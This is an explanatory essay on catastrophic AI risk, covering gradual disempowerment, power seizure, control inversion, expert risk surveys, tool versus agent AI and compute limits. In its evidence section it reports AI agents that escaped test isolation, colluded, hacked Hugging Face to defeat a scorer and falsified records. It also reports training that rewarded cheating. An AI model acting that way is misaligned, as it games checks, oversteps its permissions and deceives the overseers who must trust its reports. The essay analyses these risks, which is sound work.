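*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither a revolt by AI nor a sudden jump in its abilities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need people. In the United States, payment for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about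 70%. Governments rely on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Once AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers and decision-makers will tend to lose to one that doesn't. People will also have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI is about to acquire, so they will fall behind faster. In a simple illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so an early rise in pay would not prove that workers were safe.

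Some states that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. A government that got most of its money from AI companies could likewise have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Culture might also stop serving people. In the past, an idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an idea even after its believers were ruined.

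Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to change course.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford food or shelter. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies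 have adopted AI, by managing how society uses it and ensuring that people's needs are met.

For all this to happen, AI would have to replace people in nearly everything that matters, and people would have to fail to protect themselves by other means, such as owning shares in AI companies. By Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, the scarcest tasks become the most valuable, so people could keep some bargaining power as long as a few essential tasks still required them.

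Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it. People have fought over new technologies before and changed how societies used them. He expects the prospect of superintelligence to cause major social conflict, perhaps before it exists. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think economic and political pressures would often overcome it. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. They would be much more likely to succeed early on, while employers still feared strikes and governments still needed their taxes, so a decline slow enough to go unnoticed would be especially dangerous.

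Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major company decisions, so that people notice in time if they are losing influence. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss. Avoiding superintelligence might not be enough, since *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to much weaker AI.

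### Seizure of power by a few people

AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still be disastrous for everyone else. Nielsen argues that the basic issue is how much power superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, whether a person or the system itself. Fixing misaligned goals could even make it easier to seize power, because an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator than an unreliable one.

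To seize power, a small group in a company or government would first need AI well ahead of anyone else's. It could use that AI to break into rivals' computers, develop new weapons or manipulate public opinion. The group would then have to replace the people whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people may refuse orders to fire on a crowd or may join a coup. Autonomous weapons would carry out those orders unless someone had designed them not to, and AI surveillance could help the rulers find and stop protests before they grew.

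Other people could prevent this by keeping any one group from getting a decisive lead, or by requiring several independent bodies to approve the most dangerous uses of AI. Armies and police forces could keep people in essential roles. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, though whoever controlled the training might be able to remove that safeguard.

Such a regime could last much longer than past dictatorships. If superintelligence can reverse ageing, the ruler need not die, and if AI replaces soldiers and officials, there will be none left to rebel. Extinction is less likely by this route, because most rulers would want at least some people to survive. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive extreme concentrations of power. But some groups have wanted to kill almost everyone. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons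 that could do this, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would make such weapons much easier to develop.

### Why the builders might lose power too

A group that seized power with superintelligence might soon lose that power to the AI itself, Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025). He thinks people control an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A tool meets these conditions and makes its user more powerful. As systems become more capable and autonomous, he argues, they make more of the decisions themselves, and power passes from the users to the systems.

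He compares the builders to a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as they do. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. The staff cannot wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work around their boss, even if they mean well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), even though it is part of an argument against what his own company is trying to build.

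The analogy does not show that control is impossible. Real executives use auditors, rules and trusted deputies to direct organisations that know and do far more than any one person could follow. The builders of a superintelligence could likewise use other AI systems to monitor it as fast as it works. But they would have to trust those systems, which would not be much easier to check than the superintelligence itself.

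Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. A perfectly aligned superintelligence might do what is best for people without waiting for their instructions, as a good parent does for a small child. Some people would welcome this, but they would still be giving up control and could not take it back if they had misjudged the system. Aguirre therefore considers a race to superintelligence self-defeating, since the winner would release a power that no one could control. The difficulty of controlling superintelligence also limits the danger of a permanent human dictatorship. To seize and keep power, a group would need AI strong enough to defeat everyone else but weak enough to control, or a system that reliably shared the group's aims.

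He thinks developers might, in principle, achieve controlled superintelligence by building systems whose safety they can prove mathematically and expanding their abilities very gradually. But this would mean reversing almost everything about how companies now develop AI.

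## Evidence on how likely the catastrophe is

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often one leads to catastrophe. People who estimate the risk must rely on less direct evidence: how current AI systems misbehave, what researchers and forecasters say in surveys, and what employees of AI companies say they fear.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent a separate task, tried to isolate it from the internet and from other agents, and used weaker safeguards than in its public products. Many agents got around the isolation, found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attackers were copies of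 an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff to investigate with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them had joined the attack.

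The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, then took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

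The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected. The damage was small, but Amodei took the incident as a warning about more capable swarms. He fears that within 6 to 12 months one could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Her figure is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring that distance, but she had studied the records closely.

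OpenAI's slowness to notice the attack is almost as worrying as the attack itself. Its security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport (2026) blames OpenAI rather than its models. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation challenge. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not a catastrophe. OpenAI's negligence explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined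 an attack they could identify as wrong.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can take up harmful aims that nobody gave them and cooperate on a large scale to pursue them. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to take over the world. They were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators saw them falsify records of their actions only to fool the scorer, not people. The investigation was also limited mainly to one week, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records even though agents running on that model had taken part. They said they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

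### Misbehaviour that training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, handed in a copy and received a high score, so training reinforced the behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased over the run.

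These findings support one step in the argument about misaligned goals, which is that rewarding a score can teach a system to pursue the score instead of what its developers wanted. OpenAI found this in its own model and had little reason to exaggerate it. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

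Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because companies decide what to look for and what to publish, and a list of failures leaves out how many runs went well. Newport points out that millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems. It is also unclear whether the behaviour will get worse as models improve, since developers may learn to train it out, or more capable models may get better at hiding it.

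### A study of 272 specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

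The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%, and the estimate for misalignment fell by almost half, from about 17% to 9%, but no risk fell below 5%. However, each expert had to imagine what those precautions would be, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which ones would work.

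The 21.5% is not the chance that AI wipes out humanity, because a cyberattack that killed nobody could pass the $100 billion mark. That mark is about five times the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Adding up the 24 percentages would also be wrong, since one disaster might count under several headings.

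The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. Some volunteered, and all rated only the risks they work on, which people tend to think are important. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, although one set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

### Why the estimates differ so much

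The large surveys of AI researchers, a broader group than specialists in AI risk, are out of date. The researchers answered in 2023 and 2024, before they had seen anything like the agents of 2026.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, it asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. AI Impacts also asked the question in two other ways, one of which produced a median of 10%.

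*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. When asked an open question about what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use. Just 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. These results need not contradict the earlier survey, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening.

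O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had similar doubts about the AI Impacts questions, which he thought reflected an existential-risk point of view. These criticisms are fair, but an open question about worries gives no estimate of the risk, so it cannot replace a question that asks for probabilities.

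People who already worry about extinction might also be more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of those invited took part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but it also means that many of the answers were guesses by people who had barely considered the subject. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3% of those invited.

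Selection had a more obvious effect at a public event at Harvard on the same subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical. The organisers had also slightly changed the wording of the AI Impacts survey question, and AI had advanced for more than two years since that survey.

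Estimates depend just as much on the period they cover and the assumed speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave one answer for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

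| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists consulted by Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
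| The same panel | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |

The panel's figures range from 0.08% to 10%, so two people can quote very different numbers from the same experts. The estimate is much higher for a less severe event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel's figures for mass death all exclude a takeover that left most people alive but powerless.

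In November 2026, researchers reported that they had asked 241 language models the 2023 question and that the median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied far less than human experts' answers do, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement adds little to what people had already written.

### Warnings from inside the companies

People who work at AI companies see models and incidents that outsiders do not. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed at its website's last count. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They say there is "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support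 an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

The statement gives no probability and does not call for an immediate slowdown, which is probably part of why so many people signed it. Some signatories went much further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described a "deadly race" that no company or country was willing to leave on its own.

In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, but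 said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Joe Benton, a former manager on Anthropic's safety team, announced soon afterwards that he had left as well. He warns in the Hindustan Times article *'We may not survive this'* that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that month, said he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

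AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are open to suspicion because they also advertise how powerful the companies' products are. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that people have often dismissed such warnings as marketing, as a way for company heads to present themselves as the safest people to be in charge, or as an attempt to get rules that favour the biggest firms. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Her column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* calls the company's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic", since Anthropic says superintelligence might kill people and gives this as a reason to build it first.

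The charge has some force against executives, but it does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He had worked there for four months, and vesting takes six. Hubinger and Marks still work for the company and presumably have a financial interest in it, yet they said in public that it may be helping to build something lethal and does not know how to make it safe, which could put off investors. Coxon also claims that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, commercial interest sometimes leads companies to understate the danger.

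People who sincerely warn of extinction can still be wrong. Researchers who worry about extinction are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, where most of their colleagues share the worry, and those who resign in protest are the most worried. Insiders have good evidence about how fast models are improving and how badly some of them behave, but their views on how a superintelligence would behave rest on arguments, much the same ones that outsiders can read.

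### The case that superintelligence is not coming

Newport rejects the premise of all these warnings. He says nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that many major technical advances would have to come first. He thinks making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will work out the missing steps by improving themselves. Newport regards this as a story futurists have told since the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details. Some researchers share his doubts about scaling. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

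The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that a self-sustaining cycle of AI improvement might be much harder to achieve than its parts. He agrees that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves, for instance by rewriting their own code and testing whether the changes help, but he points out that people still choose the goal and set up the process. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have learned to make many of the components of a cell, but after 70 years they cannot get them to sustain one another.

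He also doubts that training can produce fundamentally new ideas. Developers train a model to improve a score, and he asks what score could have led a system to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, expects AI agents to end up not much better than people, because removing the bottlenecks on intelligence will take years.

A critic writing in Persuasion rejects the idea of superintelligence, arguing that intelligence is a loose name for many different skills, not a quantity that a machine can have more of. The critic also argues that self-improvement would level off, as nearly all real processes do, and that machines would not develop goals of their own. The critic thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to stop a pandemic or an asteroid.

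OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and Klainerman accepts that many of AI's recent results in mathematics are correct. But he thinks proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that inventing concepts matters more. He may be right that AI has not yet produced anything comparable to calculus. Even so, a system could be dangerous without inventing a new branch of science. The many agents that attacked Hugging Face used ordinary hacking skills and did not tire.

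Newport is right that nobody can write down a design for superintelligence, but developers could not have designed a program to solve the Navier–Stokes problem either. They trained a general model and found out afterwards what it could do. Not knowing how to build something is therefore less reassuring in AI than in, say, bridge building. The mathematical results make it harder to be confident that the remaining steps will take decades. They do not prove Newport wrong, because proofs are unusually easy to check and progress on other kinds of work has been slower.

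Recursive self-improvement is still at the stage Klainerman describes, in which people choose most of the research directions. But if AI did nearly all the work and people only approved it, progress could still become too fast for them to supervise. The sceptics' strongest point may be that such progress will run short of chips, electricity or good experiments, though nobody knows when.

The claim about goals has fared worst. Nobody asked the agents in July to attack Hugging Face or help one another cheat. These aims came from trying to pass a test, not from nothing, but most people who worry about misalignment expect harmful goals to arise in this way. The critic in Persuasion also finds it reassuring that users can read a chatbot's reasoning. The July agents wrote down their reasoning too, which later helped investigators piece together what had happened, but nobody acted on it in time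 to stop the attack.

### Forecasts without a track record

Estimates of the chance of extinction can't be tested against a track record, as weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the estimate. Sceptics conclude that a figure such as Hubinger's 10% is a feeling expressed as a number. Saeri and colleagues admit much the same about their own study, in which experts disagreed most about risks with no historical cases to count, such as misalignment.

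We can check forecasters' accuracy on nearer-term questions. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including specialists in those threats and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and these results give no good reason to trust one group over the other about extinction.

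AI Impacts agrees that its survey is not a reliable forecast but argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as if the risk is small, even if it never gives a figure. The lack of a track record is as much a reason to doubt low estimates as high ones, so someone who dismisses an estimate of 10% because nobody can test it needs some other reason to believe 0.1%.

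A few predictions can be checked soon. Amodei predicted that within 6 to 12 months, a period ending between March and September 2027, a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet. He didn't predict that one would do it, so if nothing happens, he might have been wrong about the danger, or companies might have heeded the warning.

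## The dangers of tool AI, and whether AI can be kept a tool

Most routes to catastrophe start with an AI system that acts by itself and is more capable than the people supervising it. A world that built only tools would avoid those routes. But tools can do serious harm too, and there is an old argument that they will not stay tools, because people get more out of a system that acts than out of one that only advises.

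### Harm that tools can do

Biological design models could probably do more damage than any other narrow AI. A program that designs proteins for medicines has learned a good deal about how proteins act on the body, and someone could use it to look for harmful ones. A design does nothing until someone makes the protein, so it helps that DNA suppliers use software to screen orders. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that this software missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. After they helped update it, the software caught nearly all of the versions most likely to work.

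Rules against AGI would not cover these models, which are neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre suggests that regulators should give extra scrutiny to an expert virology system even if it is narrow and only answers questions.

General models could also give dangerous people skilled help. As Keep The Future Human describes, a rich criminal could already try to hire chemists to make a new weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. An AI system might have the skills and do the work when asked. Aguirre thinks better versions of today's safeguards may be enough while companies control access to their models. But once a company publishes a model's weights, users can usually remove the safeguards, so he wants strong restrictions on which models anyone may publish.

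Governments could use AI tools to watch everyone. Face recognition can follow people through a city, and a language model can read every message they send. The forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists Amodei's own fears, which include a worldwide dictatorship that sees everything anyone does and swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill. With tools alone, a government would still need some people to carry out its orders, but fewer than past dictatorships needed.

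Companies already use AI to keep people looking at their screens. Aguirre expects them to move on to material tailored to make each person consume it compulsively, and to use AI assistants to steer what people buy. He admits that society's record with social media gives little reason for confidence. He proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He thinks stopping AGI would save many jobs from outright replacement, but that AI tools would still displace a huge number of workers over several years. He therefore expects governments will need to provide some form of basic income.

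Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive harms of this kind, even at an unprecedented scale. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than any war, but the survivors could rebuild. Voters could reverse a bad policy on jobs or advertising. If people lost control to a superintelligence, they might be unable to reverse anything. A surveillance state is the hardest to classify as reversible or permanent, because it might use its tools to prevent anyone from ever removing it.

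In March 2025, Aguirre called the risks of tools "probably manageable", at least for tools about as powerful as the best systems at the time. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so his reassurance doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### An AI that only advises

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky criticised MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the possibility that a very intelligent AI could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route better than most people could and displays it, but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would also drive there. Karnofsky imagined a general AI that worked like Google Maps. A user would ask how best to achieve some aim, and the system would list the options and their likely consequences. It would have no wish to see any of them carried out, and the user could reject a plan that looked dangerous.

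Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a month later that Google Maps is an easy case because everyone knows what a short route is, and a driver can see where it leads. A plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps and many more consequences, and a readable summary could mention only a few of them. To choose the right ones, the system would need to know what people care about, which is a large part of the problem of giving an AI good goals. A related worry is that a system trained to produce plans that users accept might learn to make bad plans sound good.

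How much this matters depends on whether people can test the advice. Claude's protein designs were safe to ask for, although nobody fully understood them, because a laboratory could make each one and see whether it bound to its target. No similar test exists for a plan to reform an economy or win a war.

### Do agents displace tools?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that even if an AI that only gave advice were safe, companies and armies that used agents would tend to beat those that didn't. One reason is that agents are faster. A trading program that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to one that didn't wait. Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next, when to use another program and how long to keep thinking.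 A developer who forbids these choices gets an AI that is worse at giving advice, as well as slower.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He agreed that AI could become superhuman at nearly everything and that it would take actions, but he saw no need for one agent with broad, long-term goals. People could instead have a large collection of services, such as one that translates documents and another that designs circuits. Each would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. If a service that a user needed didn't exist, an AI development service could build it, so the collection as a whole could do anything. For a big decision, people could ask several systems for competing plans, have other systems look for flaws, and then choose.

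Aguirre recommends this approach, though he admits it may take more engineering than training one enormous network. He thinks a limit on computing power would help, because developers could no longer choose the easier method.

By 2026, the market had mostly gone the way Branwen predicted. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Coding agents run programs, read the errors and try again. If the model only gave advice, a person would have to do all of this.

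Drexler was partly right. Most agents work on an assigned task and stop when they finish. In Anthropic's protein experiment, Claude directed a collection of narrow design programs, much as he had imagined. But companies have built most of their new services on a few general models instead of training a separate system for each. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also did not stay apart, even though they had separate tasks and OpenAI had tried to isolate them. Stronger isolation might have worked, so Drexler's design may still be sound, but dividing up the work is not enough to make it safe.

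Police find it harder to measure mistakes when a general model takes over a narrow tool's job. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that the developers of a face-matching program need examples with known answers, so they can count its mistakes and check whether it makes more of them with one ethnic group. An officer can have a general model summarise a witness statement just by asking, without any such examples. Nobody has a list of correct summaries, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. Software that looks like a narrow tool may contain a general model, and then it has the same problems. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general models in operations until there is better evidence about them.

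Rules and professional habits can slow the shift to agents. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, a radiologist still read every mammogram, although the AI system had already rated its risk. Agents spread fastest in programming, where mistakes usually do little harm and tests find them quickly. This suggests that governments could keep people in charge of particular decisions, such as medical treatment or the use of weapons. Stopping people from building agents at all would be much harder.

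### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a very capable AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model would suggest theories that could explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is to be true. An inference machine would then use all of the theories together to answer questions:

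probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent asks to run a program on a company's network. One theory, with a 90% chance of being true, implies a 0.1% risk of serious damage, and another, with a 10% chance, implies a 30% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the company accepted only risks below 1%, a Scientist AI could block the program. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the program run.

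A chatbot first learns to continue text as people would, and people lie, flatter and try to stay alive. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as something somebody wrote, and separately estimate whether it is true. Bengio hopes to use it to suggest hypotheses and experiments, and to act as a guardrail on other companies' agents, since a monitor without goals would have no reason to take an agent's side.

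In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million, to develop the idea, starting from openly available models. By then he had a design and some of the parts. His research group had found a way to train networks to sample many different explanations in proportion to their probability. In 2024 he and colleagues had also derived mathematical limits on the risk that such a guardrail would let through, and had tested them in a toy gambling game. In the real world there are far too many possible theories to add up, so a Scientist AI would have to approximate the sum. A poor approximation could miss the one theory that predicted a disaster.

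The main objection is that anyone could turn the predictions into actions. A user could ask which step would be most likely to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry it out, and then ask about the next step. This loop is an agent, and it will plan better as the predictions improve. Developers have already turned language models, which only predict text, into agents in much the same way. A Scientist AI might still be safer than today's agents, since any harmful goal would have to come from its user. But it would still need regulation covering who could use it and for what.

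### Limits on computing power, and liability

Aguirre proposes regulating AI by the amount of computation it uses, which officials can count. Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, on specialised chips. Developers would report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. Governments would ban training above 10²⁷ operations and running above 10²⁰ per second. A cluster working at the speed limit would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. If a small model is trained on a larger model's output, its count would include the operations used to train the larger model, so a developer could not get around the cap by making a compact copy.

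These limits are enforceable because so few companies make the equipment. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The makers could build checks into the hardware. A chip could be designed to connect only to approved chips, which would limit cluster size, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Timing its reply to a signal from a known station could also show roughly where it was, because no reply can travel faster than light. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would collect the reports.

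The caps are mainly a defence against superintelligence. To discourage AGI, Aguirre relies on liability, because legislators could introduce it sooner than full regulation. Developers of systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if they had taken reasonable care. Everyone who helped build the system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal charges for the worst negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or trained and run with less than a tenth of the permitted computing power.

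Aguirre's proposed rules would do little harm to narrow research. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Aguirre would let developers train such systems without permission. The rules would be much stricter for the general agents that now run scientists' narrow tools. He counts a model as autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, which describes most frontier models of late 2026. Developers of those models would need approval before training and a safety guarantee before release.

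The limits would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and the cap would eventually cover machines that ordinary businesses own.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

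Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with a training limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Countries would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The halt might last for decades, until researchers had shown for years that they could solve alignment problems. People could keep using existing models.

The table shows these limits beside estimates for some well-known systems. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released with several partners in 2025.

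| Operations in training | System or proposed limit |
| --- | --- |
| About 2 × 10²⁰ | AlphaFold, from Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 |
| 10²² | Treaty: approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²⁴ | Treaty: ban above this |
| About 2 × 10²⁴ | Evo 2 |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | Aguirre: developers report models above this |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
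| 10²⁷ | Aguirre: ban above this |

AlphaFold would not need approval under the treaty even with 20 times the computing power in the table. But Evo 2 is over the limit for a complete ban, even though it is a narrow biology model. Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as driverless cars. Inspectors would then have to decide whether a model that can write DNA sequences counts as safe. Work on large biological models could therefore be the most important narrow research that the treaty puts at risk, though some people would consider that a benefit.

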